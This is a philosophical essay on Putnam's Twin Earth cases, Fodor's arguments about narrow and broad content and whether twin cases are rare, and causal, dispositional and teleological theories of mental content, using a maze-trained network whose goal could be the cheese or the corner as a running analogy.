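# Whether Twin Earth cases are rare for minds but common for trained networks

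## What Twin Earth shows and what narrow content was meant to do

A Twin Earth case is a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind in which two subjects match in every internal respect but think about different things, only because their surroundings differ. In the original case, Oscar lives on Earth and drinks water, while his duplicate lives on a distant planet whose lakes hold another liquid that looks and tastes just like water. Both use the word "water", but the more popular view among philosophers is that they mean and think about different things when they use it.

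A similar puzzle arises with AI systems. Suppose engineers train a program to navigate mazes by rewarding it whenever it reaches a piece of cheese, which is always in the same corner. The program becomes very good at this, but its goal could be to reach the cheese or to reach the corner. Its training record fits either goal equally well, and the difference shows only when someone moves the cheese, as researchers have since done.

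For years Jerry Fodor defended a kind of content that the two Oscars would share, but he gave it up in 1994, arguing that such pairs do not occur in worlds like ours. That assumption may be safe for people, but it is much less obviously safe for trained networks if training often presents them with two things that always occur together.

### Content, broad and narrow

Content is what a mental or computational state represents, for example that there is water in the glass. A belief with that content is true if there is water in the glass and false if there isn't.

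An intrinsic property does not depend on a thing's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives the example of a penny. Its shape is intrinsic, but its being in someone's pocket is not, since the same penny could lie on a table. An intrinsic duplicate of the penny must have the same shape but could be anywhere. Narrow content is intrinsic too. It depends only on what is inside the subject, so any intrinsic duplicate of the subject shares it. Broad content, also called wide content, depends partly on the environment, so duplicates can differ in it.

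Most people who considered the matter would probably take all content to be narrow. Descartes supposed that his perceptions and beliefs could be exactly as they were even if the world were nothing like them, which seems to presuppose that no change outside him could alter what his beliefs were about. Twin Earth is an argument against this assumption.

### Two planets and one word

In *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, Hilary Putnam (1975) challenged a pair of assumptions. The first is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning fixes its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Together they imply that two speakers in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things.

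Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet very like Earth except that the liquid in its oceans has a long chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. XYZ falls as rain and quenches thirst, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell it from water. In 1750, neither planet had the chemistry to distinguish the two liquids. Oscar on Earth and Twin Oscar on Twin Earth may then have had the same feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. But Putnam argued that Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, as their successors' words would two centuries later.

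Putnam argues that the word "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, when no speaker could have told XYZ from water, because of how people introduce such words. Someone points at a glass and calls the stuff "water", meaning this and whatever is the same liquid as this. Whether something is the same liquid normally depends on its underlying structure, which may take any amount of research to discover. So an Earth speaker of 1750 who came across XYZ and called it "water" would have been mistaken, even though nobody could yet have detected the mistake. Putnam summed this up in the slogan that "meanings" just ain't in the head.

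Putnam was writing about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon noted that his point also applies to thoughts, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* recounts. Oscar believes that water is wet. Twin Oscar has a belief that plays the same role in his life, but he has never seen water or talked about it, so his belief is about XYZ.

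The human body is mostly water, so Twin Oscar cannot strictly be a duplicate of Oscar. Putnam's other examples avoid this problem. He admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same, yet his word "elm" still meant elms. A molecule-for-molecule double of him, on a planet where the two names were switched, would mean beeches by "elm".

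The two liquids need not be as alike as the story suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may differ in observable ways, provided Oscar and Twin Oscar have not observed the differences. Putnam's own example of aluminium and molybdenum supports this. He imagines a Twin Earth where pots and pans are made of molybdenum and are called "aluminum". A metallurgist could easily spot the switch, but ordinary cooks on the two planets are still twins. Look-alike kinds are therefore two different kinds of thing that a given subject has not told apart.

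The Twin Earth case also depends on each Oscar's samples all being of one kind. Putnam compares jade, a word that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have quite different compositions and structures but the same distinctive texture. If H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, "water" would likewise have covered both, and a visitor to Twin Earth would report that the lakes there hold the XYZ kind of water. If the samples had enough different structures, surface appearance would determine what counted as water, and hidden structure would be irrelevant. A twin case therefore requires one subject's history to contain only one kind and the other subject's history to contain only the other. If the kinds mix, the difference in content disappears.

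In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), Burge extended the lesson from chemistry to society. He described a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis but comes to think, wrongly, that it has spread to his thigh. He then imagined a variant in which the patient has the same bodily history, but doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. Burge argued that the patient in the variant has no beliefs about arthritis at all, and that the thought he would express by saying "My arthritis has spread to my thigh" could well be true.

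Some philosophers reject these verdicts. Eddy Zemach objected early on that pointing at a glass of water in 1750 would not have singled out H2O, and that Putnam only stipulated that it did. Gabriel Segal pointed out that concepts such as ghost and phlogiston guide people's reasoning even though they refer to nothing. If those concepts explain behaviour without help from the environment, perhaps the concept of water does too. Experimental philosophers have also found that people's intuitions about such cases differ. This disagreement doesn't affect the point on which the rest depends, that two subjects can be internally alike but related differently to their environments.

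### The argument from causal powers

None of this would trouble psychology if psychologists could leave content out of their explanations, but content is what ordinary explanations of behaviour run on. Someone goes to the kitchen because she wants water and believes there is a tap there. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor argued that broad content is the wrong sort of content for this job. The argument has three premises:

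1. Mental states cause behaviour by virtue of their content.
2. A thing's causal powers, its capacities to produce effects, are intrinsic to it, so duplicates have the same ones.
3. Broad content is not intrinsic, so duplicates can differ in it.

If the two Oscars have the same causal powers but different broad contents, broad content cannot give their thoughts the power to cause behavior. By the first premise, some content does, so their thoughts must also have narrow content.

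Nearly all the debate has been about the second premise. One argument for it is that causation is local, so a person's surroundings can affect what they do only by first changing something in them. Another is that powers should be compared under the same circumstances. An astronaut on the Moon can easily lift a hundred-kilogram weight that someone on Earth cannot, but this doesn't show that the astronaut is stronger. Similarly, Oscar gets water from his tap and Twin Oscar gets XYZ from his, but they would get the same thing from the same tap.

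Burge's main reply was that local causation is compatible with broad classification, because a science usually identifies causal powers relative to a normal environment. For example, a surgeon might successfully replace a heart with a similar organ whose function is to pump waste, and it would still be reasonable to count the two as different kinds of organ. This seems right as an objection to a general rule about science, but it is less persuasive in Oscar's case. A biologist who learns that an organ is a heart learns what it normally does in the body, whereas learning which liquid Oscar's thoughts are about doesn't help predict where he will walk or what sounds he will make.

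By 1991 Fodor had conceded that sciences routinely classify things by their relations (being a planet is a relation to a star), and he proposed a test to separate legitimate relations from broad content. A difference between two causes counts as a difference in causal power only if its link to the difference in their effects is more than a conceptual truth. Broad content fails this test because thoughts about water lead to drilling for water and thoughts about twin-water lead to drilling for twin-water, which follows from how we describe the drilling.

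Lynne Rudder Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, answered with an example about quiz shows. Two contestants are duplicates from different communities. "Jade" covers both jadeite and nephrite in the first community, but only jadeite in the second. Each contestant's host holds up a piece of nephrite and asks what it is. Both contestants say that it is jade, but only the one from the first community wins the grand prize. No conceptual truth connects beliefs about jadeite with losing answers, so the difference in broad content passes Fodor's test.

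The example succeeds against the test as Fodor worded it. But the two contestants make the same sounds at the same moment, and they stop being duplicates only when one hears applause and the other hears groans. Broad content explains how the world responded to the answer, which may be what somebody wants to know, but it didn't help predict the answer. The same distinction between what a subject will do and how well it will turn out by some outside standard applies to the maze program. An engineer may care about where it runs or about whether it ends up at the cheese.

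### Narrow content as a function

If Fodor's 1987 argument works, we still need to say what content the two Oscars share. A natural first candidate is a description such as "the clear, odourless liquid that fills the lakes around here", which both could accept. But "liquid" and "lake" may also have broad contents, and replacing them with further descriptions may only raise the same problem for the new words.

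Fodor's proposal avoids descriptions. He took his cue from David Kaplan's work on demonstratives, words such as "this" and "that". The word "I" shows the idea most simply: everyone who speaks English uses it by the same rule, and the rule picks out a different person depending on who is speaking. Fodor treated the concept of water similarly. Its narrow content is a function, in the mathematician's sense of a rule that takes an input and returns an output. The input is an environment and the output is a broad content. For the two Oscars, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* gives these values:

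| Environment | Broad content of the concept "water" |
|---|---|
| Earth | H2O |
| Twin Earth | XYZ |

Oscar and Twin Oscar have the same table and differ only in which row applies to them. So Fodor can agree with Putnam that their thoughts are about different liquids and still say that whatever drives their behaviour is the same in both.

The environment that determines what a thought is about is mainly the one in which the thinker acquired the concept. If someone moved Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, he would still be thinking about H2O the next morning, and would probably mistake the XYZ in his glass for it. Many philosophers add that if he stayed long enough, his thoughts would gradually come to be about XYZ without his noticing any change. So the function's input has to include the thinker's history as well as his present location.

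Philosophers also wanted narrow content for other purposes. Saul Kripke described a Frenchman, Pierre, who grows up believing that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty, later moves to London, learns English there without translating, and decides that London is not pretty. He never finds out that the two names refer to the same city. His beliefs contradict each other in broad content, yet he has reasoned sensibly from the information he had. A content that reflects how things look to Pierre would explain why his reasoning is sensible. Critics have doubted that Fodor's function is content, since it does not determine by itself whether a thought is true.

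### The same distinctions for a trained network

Applying any of this to the maze program requires a few terms from machine learning. The program is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to compute its outputs from its inputs.

- **Weights** are those numbers, and training consists in adjusting them until the network does better.
- **Training data** are the examples or episodes the network learns from, in this case the mazes and what happened in each.
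- **Reward** is the score that the designers' rule assigns to the program's behaviour, such as one point for reaching the cheese.
- A **policy** is the rule, stored in the weights, that turns what an agent observes into actions.
- **Deployment** is the use of the network after training, possibly in situations unlike any in the training data.

Two networks with the same design, weights and initial memory contents are intrinsic duplicates. Given the same inputs, they will do the same things, apart from any randomness. A narrow description of the maze program's goal would have to be true of every such copy, whatever its designers had meant to reward, while a broad description can refer to the cheese.

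The reward rule belongs to the policy's training environment, not to the weights, so in Fodor's scheme it helps select the row of the table, along with the mazes themselves. Deployment resembles Oscar's overnight trip to the other planet, except that Oscar had encountered only one of the two liquids, while the cheese and the corner appeared together in every maze the program trained on.

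## Fodor's argument that twin cases do not trouble psychology

Fodor later abandoned the function from environments to contents that he had defended in *Psychosemantics*. In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), he argued that psychologists could explain behaviour with broad content alone. He still agreed with Putnam about the two Oscars, but now held that such pairs are too exceptional to matter to a science of the mind.

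Aydede and Robbins (2001), in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, quote Fodor's warning that he was not going to argue that psychological laws should be broad. He wanted to show only that the usual arguments against broad laws are unconvincing on balance, and that "maybe narrow content is superfluous." Since he did not claim to prove that psychology is broad, a critic has to show that the exceptional pairs cause problems for broad laws.

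### Why content and computation might come apart

Lee (1995), in *Review of Jerry Fodor (1994), "The Elm and the Expert"*, explains that Fodor's problem came from holding three views at once. Fodor thought that psychological laws are stated in terms of content, as ordinary explanations of behaviour are. He also thought that content is a relation to the world, a kind of information, roughly in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. Finally, he thought that computations in the brain carry out the laws.

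The view about computation goes back to Fodor's work in the 1970s. He took believing and wanting to be computational relations to sentences in a "language of thought", as Rey recounts in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*. Fodor called this language Mentalese. A computation depends only on the form of its symbols, much as a program can alphabetize a list of words without access to their meanings.

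The form of a symbol is inside the head, but its relation to water is not. So it is hard to see how getting the form right could guarantee the relation. Fodor compared this to expecting that someone who has ears must have siblings. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, turn the difficulty into an argument with three premises:

1. If psychological states essentially have content, and computations carry them out, then some computational condition must be sufficient for having a given content.
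2. Content is a relation to the world.
3. No computational condition is sufficient for a relation to the world.

If all three premises are true, Fodor has to give up either content or computation. Narrow content had let him avoid this choice, because it is not a relation to the world. After he abandoned narrow content, he rejected the first premise instead.

### A reliable link is enough

Fodor's reply was that a sufficient condition is more than psychologists need. They need only that content and computation go together reliably.

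Fodor compared the link between content and computation to the link between being a dollar bill and looking like one. Whether a piece of paper is a dollar bill depends on where it came from, and a perfect forgery would look just the same. Yet people accept bills on their looks and are almost always right, because the police catch counterfeiters. The two properties go together very reliably, though neither guarantees the other. Brook and Stainton add that, for Fodor, whatever links content to computation must be at work now, as the police are. An account of how evolution once fitted minds to their surroundings would not be enough.

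It is also enough for the link to hold in the actual world and in nomologically near ones, which obey the actual laws of nature and differ little from the actual world. A planet with a different chemistry is therefore irrelevant. But Fodor needs more than the link having held so far, because it would also have to hold if Oscar had grown up one valley further west.

Even in these worlds the link may sometimes fail, because the laws of psychology hold only *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. If a thirsty man does not reach for the glass in front of him because he has just had a stroke, no psychologist will conclude that thirst has nothing to do with drinking. His case is an exception to the law rather than a counterexample that refutes it. According to Brook and Stainton, failures are mere exceptions as long as they are infrequent and follow no pattern, and the lack of a pattern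 matters more than the infrequency.

If one dollar bill in a million is a forgery, and the forgeries turn up anywhere, looks are an excellent guide to whether a bill is real. If the same number of forgeries all came from one cash machine, looks would still be a good guide for most people, but not for that machine's customers. The maze program's failure to separate its two possible goals also has a persistent cause, the way its designers laid out the mazes.

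Fodor worried about two sorts of failure. Someone may have two different symbols with the same content, which philosophers call a Frege case. Or the same computational state may go with two different contents, as it does with twins and with people who rely on experts. Fodor treated the two sorts differently, and his best-known principle applies only to Frege cases.

### Oedipus and informational equilibrium

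Pierre, with his two names for London, is a Frege case, named after the logician Gottlob Frege. Fodor's example was Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother. Since Jocasta was his mother, in broad content he both wanted and did not want to marry the same woman.

Oedipus's case looks like a counterexample to an ordinary psychological law. As Aydede and Robbins put it, if someone wants something to be the case and believes he can bring it about, then, other things being equal, he will try to. Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother and believed he could avoid it. If only broad content counts, he met the law's conditions but tried to marry her.

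Fodor answered that this hardly ever happens. "What happened to Oedipus was exceptional enough to write a play about", he wrote (quoted in Lee). He relied on a principle of informational equilibrium, that agents normally know the facts that matter to what they are doing, and would normally do the same thing even if they learned everything relevant.

The principle does not help with twin cases. Oscar may be in perfect equilibrium, since learning that his glass contains H2O would not stop him from drinking it, and Twin Oscar would likewise still drink if he learned that his glass contains XYZ. Both would be acting on all the facts that matter to them, but they would still be a twin case.

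Fodor derived the principle from three claims. First, you cannot choose one option over another unless you believe you would still prefer it if you knew all the facts. Second, if the beliefs behind an action are false, it can succeed only by accident. Third, no psychology of belief and desire can treat the normal success of rational action as an accident.

Aydede and Robbins accept that cases like Oedipus's are rare, and even that their rarity is no accident, but they deny that this entitles Fodor to set them aside. If exceptions are allowed too easily, a law that one thing causes another, other things being equal, amounts only to the claim that it does so unless it doesn't. They suggest allowing exceptions only for cases that are relatively rare and also involve some sort of pathology, as the stroke does. Oedipus's case doesn't meet the second condition, because nothing was wrong with his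 reasoning. The play works partly because he is so like us.

They then ask what "normally" means in Fodor's principle. If it means "usually", the principle is probably true, but it does not exclude Oedipus, who knew who people were on almost every other occasion of his life and so was a statistically normal agent. If it means that an agent counts as normal on a given occasion only when he knows the relevant facts, then Oedipus is excluded when he killed his father and when he married his mother. But then Fodor needs an independent argument for excluding these cases, or he is excluding them merely by definition. His three claims don't supply one, because the fact that rational actions tend to succeed does not imply that any particular one will.

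They also think Fodor's claim about choice is false, and they give an example. A diabetic who needs sugar at once, but also has to watch his cholesterol, is choosing between an orange sweet and a green one. He believes the orange sweets contain cholesterol but no mint. The green ones are probably free of cholesterol, but he thinks there may be a one in ten chance that they contain mint, and he has a mint allergy that could kill him. He takes the orange sweet, which is plainly rational, although he believes he would probably have taken the green one if he had known all the facts.

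Fodor suggested to them that psychologists could idealise away from choices with such lopsided stakes, as physicists ignore friction. They replied that friction interferes with a rolling ball, but lopsided stakes don't interfere with rational choice in any comparable way. This seems right, since one purpose of rational choice is to weigh small chances of disaster.

Fodor's remaining worry is that, if Frege cases were not exceptions, nothing would connect acting rationally with succeeding. Aydede and Robbins explain the connection more simply, saying that rational people act on well-justified beliefs, which tend to be true. They credit Jesse Prinz's "Is Narrow Content Superfluous?" with much the same point. Prinz also described a rational action that succeeds only by luck, which counts against any argument that requires rational success never to be accidental. D. Arjo argued in "Sticking Up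 for Oedipus" (1996) that psychology need not explain why people usually succeed.

Fodor's critics have the stronger argument here. Everyone who has seen the play can explain that Oedipus married Jocasta because he didn't know she was his mother. A psychology that includes this explanation is better than one that leaves his case out, provided there is a workable notion of narrow content. Aydede and Robbins admit that this is a real condition. They also note that Fodor's earlier account of narrow content, as a function from environments to contents, would not have explained Frege cases involving names.

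Fodor also explained Oedipus by appeal to symbols rather than content. "Jocasta" and "my mother" are different symbols in Mentalese, so computations can treat them differently even if their content is the same. He kept this division in *Concepts* (1998), where content is purely broad and the way a thought presents its object is a matter of syntax. In *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, Aydede (1998) objected that two people could not then share a concept, though Fodor himself required that they could. *The Language of Thought*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Susan Schneider, supports her claim that certain Frege cases are still a difficulty for Fodor.

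### Elms and experts

The title of Fodor's book refers to Putnam's admission that he could not tell an elm from a beech. This case differs from that of water in 1750 because experts can tell the two trees apart. Putnam concluded that the experts' ability helps determine what the layman's word means.

Fodor thought that this confused what a word means with how people find out whether it applies. According to Lee, he compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment. A chemist tests a liquid with litmus paper so that she will believe it is acidic only if it is. A layman can use a botanist in the same way to find out whether a tree is an elm. The botanist is an instrument that connects the layman's thoughts to elms, and is no more part of what "elm" means than litmus paper is part of what "acid" means.

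Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, calls Fodor's remarks on such concepts very sketchy and doubts that the account can succeed. Even if it does, it solves only half of the problem, which is how a layman who cannot recognise elms can still think about them. The layman also has a double on the planet where the names "elm" and "beech" are switched, and the botanists there lead the double to beeches. The two men are in the same computational state but their thoughts have different contents, and Fodor needed such cases to be rare. His treatment of the expert cases therefore depends on what he says about twins.

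### Impossible, distant or rare

Three different claims about twins have become attached to Fodor's name:

- Twin cases would break the laws of nature.
- Twin cases obey the laws of nature, but they do not occur in the actual world or in any world near it.
- Twin cases do occur, but only as rare accidents.

It matters which of these claims Fodor held. A single real pair would refute both the claim that twin cases are impossible and the claim that they are absent from nearby worlds, since no world is nearer to the actual one than itself. Refuting the claim that they are rare accidents would take a great many pairs, or a regular source of them.

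Lee reports that Fodor thought Twin Earths were nomologically impossible, and Fodor did think this of Putnam's original case. Water behaves as it does because of its structure, and the actual laws of chemistry don't seem to allow a liquid with a very different structure to behave the same way. If that is right, there is no XYZ for anyone to think about.

But Fodor admits that his treatment of XYZ doesn't generalise. In a passage that Aydede quotes from pages 30 and 31 of the book, he calls it "brusque" and says it would be foolhardy to claim that twin cases as such are nomologically impossible. He accepts that such cases occur, and mentions jade, but claims that "it is reasonable to treat them as accidents".

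Brook and Stainton, citing pages 38 and 39, attribute to Fodor the stronger claim that twin cases do not occur in our world or in any nomologically near one. This is hard to reconcile with the remark about jade, unless Fodor had only Putnam's liquids in mind there. The passage Aydede quotes is more explicit and supports only the claim that twins are rare accidents, which is also the easiest version to defend.

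Fodor says that even an accidental twin case would require extra laws in a psychology that uses only broad content. Imagine two villages whose people have never met. All the jade near one village is jadeite, all the jade near the other is nephrite, and nobody in either place could tell the two minerals apart. Villagers in both places dig for the green stone, polish it and give it as a wedding present. If, as Fodor assumes in defending broad content here, the two villages' thoughts are about different minerals, a psychologist who uses only broad content needs one law about people who want jadeite and another about people who want nephrite. Narrow content would let her replace them with a single law.

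Fodor concedes that the broad psychologist would miss this generalisation, but he regards it as spurious. That seems too strong. If the villagers are alike inside, that explains why they behave alike, and the only coincidence is that their hills contained different minerals. Fodor would do better to say that the loss is small. If only a few such villages exist, writing two laws where one would do is a minor nuisance, and perhaps worth accepting to avoid the obscurities of narrow content. But the nuisance grows with the number of villages, and accepting it would be hard to justify if something were producing them regularly.

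Twins also differ here from Oedipus, who did the opposite of what a broad law predicts. The villagers break no law, because each digs for the mineral they want, whether jadeite or nephrite. So they don't need to be excused as victims of some pathology, as Oedipus would on Aydede and Robbins's standard. A broad psychology can be true of every twin in the world and still be clumsy, because it describes the same pattern of behaviour many times.

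Segal (2009), in *Keep making sense*, argues against Fodor that all concepts except those of particular individuals have narrow content. If he is right, both villages share one concept of jade, and Fodor has no difference between their concepts to explain away.

### The missing mechanism

Brook and Stainton complain that Fodor, after drawing the analogy with the police, doesn't say what does the policing in each kind of case. For twins, he says only that the cases do not arise. Brook and Stainton allow that this may well be true, but argue that a mechanism would then have nothing to do. They compare Fodor's appeal to a mechanism with telling someone who asks why there aren't lots of elephants on Lake Ontario that there is a mechanism.

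Fodor comes closer to naming a mechanism for Frege cases. He says that creatures with beliefs and desires always have some way of making sure that they generally know the facts their success depends on. But Brook and Stainton point out that this works only if the relevant information is available. Oedipus lacked the information he needed, and Fodor's account leaves it a matter of luck that most of us have it. The only possible mechanism they can think of is natural selection, but Fodor had little enthusiasm for evolutionary arguments and had asked for a mechanism that works in the present.

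Brook and Stainton think Fodor does worst with a kind of case from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, such as its ears, so no change in the speaker's surroundings can show whether a word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Fodor proposed to look at which inferences the speaker accepts. An ear can be part of a rabbit and also part of the front half of a rabbit, but nothing can be both a whole rabbit and the front half of one. A speaker who never accepts that combination therefore means whole rabbits. Brook and Stainton reply that this is only a fact about how the speaker handles symbols. They say Fodor gives no mechanism that ties it to a difference in content, and no reason to think he can do without one. They would look instead at how rabbits and their parts cause the speaker to use the word, since two things that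 always occur together may still play different causal roles.

For twins, they treat the missing mechanism as a minor fault, because Fodor's conclusion doesn't need one. That is fair if his claim is only about twins that have turned up so far. But he also needs the link between content and computation to hold in nearby worlds, and an unexplained absence of twins is poor evidence that it does. Climate and geography explain why Lake Ontario has no elephants, and they give us reason to expect none next year. Chemistry likewise explains why there is no XYZ and gives us reason to expect none. Nothing comparable rules out a second pair of jade villages, because which minerals lie in which hills, and who digs there, could easily have been different.

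Fodor can reasonably say that twin cases are rare among the people psychologists have studied. But without a mechanism to explain it, this rarity is weak evidence about subjects with very different histories, such as the maze program.

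## How theories of content decide whether duplicates differ

Two people are a twin case only if they are alike inside, live among different look-alike kinds, and have thoughts that differ in content. Philosophers disagree about when the third condition is met. The jade villagers counted as twins only because Fodor assumed that one village's thoughts were about jadeite and the other's about nephrite. Whether that assumption holds depends on what fixes the content of a thought, and Fodor's own theory of content seems to rule it out.

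### What has caused the thought

On a causal theory of content, a thought is about whatever has actually caused thoughts of that type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with an example from Dennis Stampe. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera, not because it resembles her.

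Similarly, H2O caused all of Oscar's thoughts about what he calls water, and XYZ caused all of Twin Oscar's. Their thoughts are therefore about different liquids, although the twins are internally identical. Brook and Stainton point out that Fodor relied on this theory when he argued that twins are too rare to matter.

In its simplest form, though, the causal theory cannot account for mistakes. Suppose a woman sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog. If thoughts of that type are about whatever causes them, hers are about dogs or foxes, and she is right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". It also arises if Oscar travels to Twin Earth, sips XYZ and thinks of it as water. His thoughts are then about H2O or XYZ, so he is right too. Putnam's verdict is that Oscar is mistaken. To preserve it, a causal theorist must say which causes count, perhaps only those from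 when Oscar learned the word.

### What would cause it

Fodor preferred a dispositional theory, on which a thought is about whatever would cause thoughts of that type, whether or not it ever has. One attraction is that the theory explains how people can think about unicorns, which have never caused anything but would cause unicorn thoughts if they existed.

But Oscar would call XYZ "water" if someone gave him a glass of it, and Twin Oscar would say the same of H2O. Brook and Stainton conclude that the two men have the same dispositions, so on this theory their thoughts have the same content. Fodor therefore didn't need to argue that Twin Earth cases are rare.

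Brook and Stainton think the dispositional theory makes Oedipus harder to explain, however. On the causal theory, his symbols "Jocasta" and "my mother" have the same content because the same woman caused both. On the dispositional theory, a single disposition would have to give both symbols that content, and they can't find one, because Oedipus was disposed to use the two symbols on different occasions.

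A defender of Fodor might reply that dispositions can depend on the environment. Oscar would then have a disposition linked to H2O, and Twin Oscar a different one linked to XYZ. Brook and Stainton answer that nothing could have made the two men's dispositions different before either liquid had actually affected them, so the reply brings back the causal theory. They add that a disposition that makes no difference to what anyone does, or would do in any circumstances, isn't really a disposition.

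Their answers work if the test is to put both men in front of the same glass. But some dispositions depend on surroundings. A key can open a particular front door until someone changes the lock, although the key stays the same. In the same way, H2O is the only thing around Oscar that would make him say "water". So the reply may work if only nearby causes count, but then "nearby" has to be defined.

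### Fodor's attempts to keep the twins apart

Fodor's full theory is more elaborate, because it also has to solve the disjunction problem. On the encyclopedia's account, a mental symbol means dog if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that dogs cause the symbol.
2. Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because dogs do, while dogs would cause it anyway.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, whatever the order in which the person learned things.

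Foxes cause the symbol only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still cause it if foxes stopped. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence. On his theory, the symbol therefore means dog, and applying it to a fox is a mistake.

This relation doesn't hold between look-alike kinds. If a villager can't tell jadeite from nephrite, anything that stops one mineral from causing his symbol will also stop the other. The encyclopedia, drawing on Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, concludes that the symbol cannot mean jadeite, nephrite or even jade. Aydede concludes instead that such a symbol applies to either kind, so Oscar's means "H2O or XYZ". On both accounts, duplicates have the same content.

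Fodor tried to avoid this result by arguing that speakers have a settled policy of using "water" only for stuff of the same kind as water, so Oscar would stop applying the word to XYZ if he could tell the two liquids apart. Aydede objects that a policy is itself a mental state with content, so it can't help explain where content comes from. Fodor also had a version without policies, which considered only what Oscar's symbol would respond to if he could tell the liquids apart. But Oscar would have to learn some chemistry to tell them apart, and that would change his dispositions. The theory concerns his current dispositions, and he is currently disposed to apply the word to both liquids.

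Fodor also suggested counting only the causes that a person could really meet. Oscar's word "water" then means H2O alone if the nearest XYZ is too far away for him to reach in his lifetime, but it covers both liquids if XYZ is close by and he has missed it only by accident. Aydede replies that nobody could really meet a unicorn either, yet Fodor's theory depends on what unicorns would cause.

He also doubts there is a principled way to draw the line. Suppose the only route between two communities is a mountain pass that a strict taboo forbids anyone to cross, or one that people won't have the means to cross for another twenty generations. Or suppose an alien spaceship may suddenly carry people from one side to the other. As Aydede understood him, Fodor refused to say which possibilities count and thought he didn't have to.

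The suggestion would at least help Fodor keep twin cases rare. Two jade villages in neighbouring valleys would no longer be a twin case, because people in either village could easily have come across the other mineral. Only villages thoroughly cut off from each other would qualify. But it would be strange if a landslide that permanently blocked the pass could change what everyone in both villages was thinking about.

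### Narrow content under another name

If these attempts fail, Fodor's theory gives Oscar and Twin Oscar the same content. Aydede argues that this content is in effect the narrow content Fodor claimed to have given up.

Fodor's old function paired Earth with H2O, Twin Earth with XYZ, and so on. On the dispositional theory, the content of "water" is everything that would cause the symbol in any of those environments, so it is "H2O or XYZ or ..." on every planet. Both the function and this list depend only on the thinker's internal dispositions, so duplicates must share them.

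Aydede says the new theory is only more or less equivalent to the old function, since it covers only environments that the laws of nature allow. Its list of liquids also leaves out which liquid goes with which planet. But unlike the function, the list is enough to determine when a thought is true. The thought that there is H2O or XYZ in the glass is true if the glass contains either.

The list conflicts with Putnam's verdict, since it implies that an Earth speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been right. Most philosophers would take this to refute the theory, but Aydede thinks the conflict may be welcome. He suggests that psychologists need more than one notion of content, and illustrates this with marine bacteria that Dretske discussed.

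The bacteria have internal magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward, so it guides them away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would poison them. If someone moved them to the southern hemisphere, the magnets would guide them up to the surface and they would die. The magnets carry information about the direction of magnetic north across all the places the bacteria might be, and if we consider only the northern hemisphere, they also carry information about the direction of oxygen-free water.

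Aydede thinks both descriptions are legitimate, but that the one covering every environment is better for predicting what an organism will do, and the local one is better for explaining how it finds its way around and survives. This seems right about the bacteria, which swim towards magnetic north in both hemispheres. Someone who expected them always to swim towards oxygen-free water would be wrong in the south. So Aydede's proposal doesn't help Fodor do without narrow content, because duplicates share the content that best predicts behaviour.

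### What the thought is for

According to a teleological theory of content, a thought is about whatever it was selected or trained to respond to. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on both temperature and air pressure, and people could use the same tube to measure either. Its function determines which one it measures. A thing can also fail to perform its function, so a teleological theory allows for mistakes.

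Whether Oscar's and Twin Oscar's thoughts differ in content therefore depends on their histories. If Oscar's ancestors survived by drinking H2O and Twin Oscar's by drinking XYZ, natural selection may have given their thoughts different contents. But the jade villagers probably share most of their ancestors, and natural selection is unlikely to have favoured anyone for finding jade in particular. Any difference between the villagers' thoughts would have to come from what people learned in each village.

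Dretske proposed that learning can give a mental state its function. Suppose a teacher trains a child on dogs, in good light, until she reliably recognises them. On Dretske's account, if she later takes a fox for a dog, she is making a mistake. Fodor objected that if she had seen a fox just before the training ended, she would have taken it for a dog then too, so she may just as well have learned to recognise things that are either dogs or foxes. The teacher meant her to learn about dogs, but a theory of where content comes from can't rely on the teacher's intentions. The objection applies equally to a villager who learned about jade from pieces of jadeite but would have accepted nephrite at any time.

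Teleological theorists also disagree about which feature a mental state represents when several occur together, such as the look of a fly and its value as food to a frog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Karen Neander takes a perceptual state to be about the features that the senses respond to, while Ruth Millikan takes it to be about what made the response useful. Oscar's eyes respond to a clear liquid, not its hidden structure, so on Neander's theory his and Twin Oscar's perceptual states may be about the same thing when they look at a lake. On Millikan's theory, Oscar's state is more likely to be about H2O, because H2O kept his ancestors alive.

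### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman example (1987) tests how much history can matter. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. Davidson said that the duplicate couldn't recognise his friends, since it had never met them, and that he didn't see how it could have any thoughts. Millikan's *On Swampkinds* quotes him alongside a passage from her own 1984 book, where she describes a similar accident and says the duplicate would have "no ideas, no beliefs, no intentions" because its evolutionary history would be wrong.

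Swampman and Davidson differ even more than the two Oscars do, because on a standard teleological theory Swampman doesn't think about anything.

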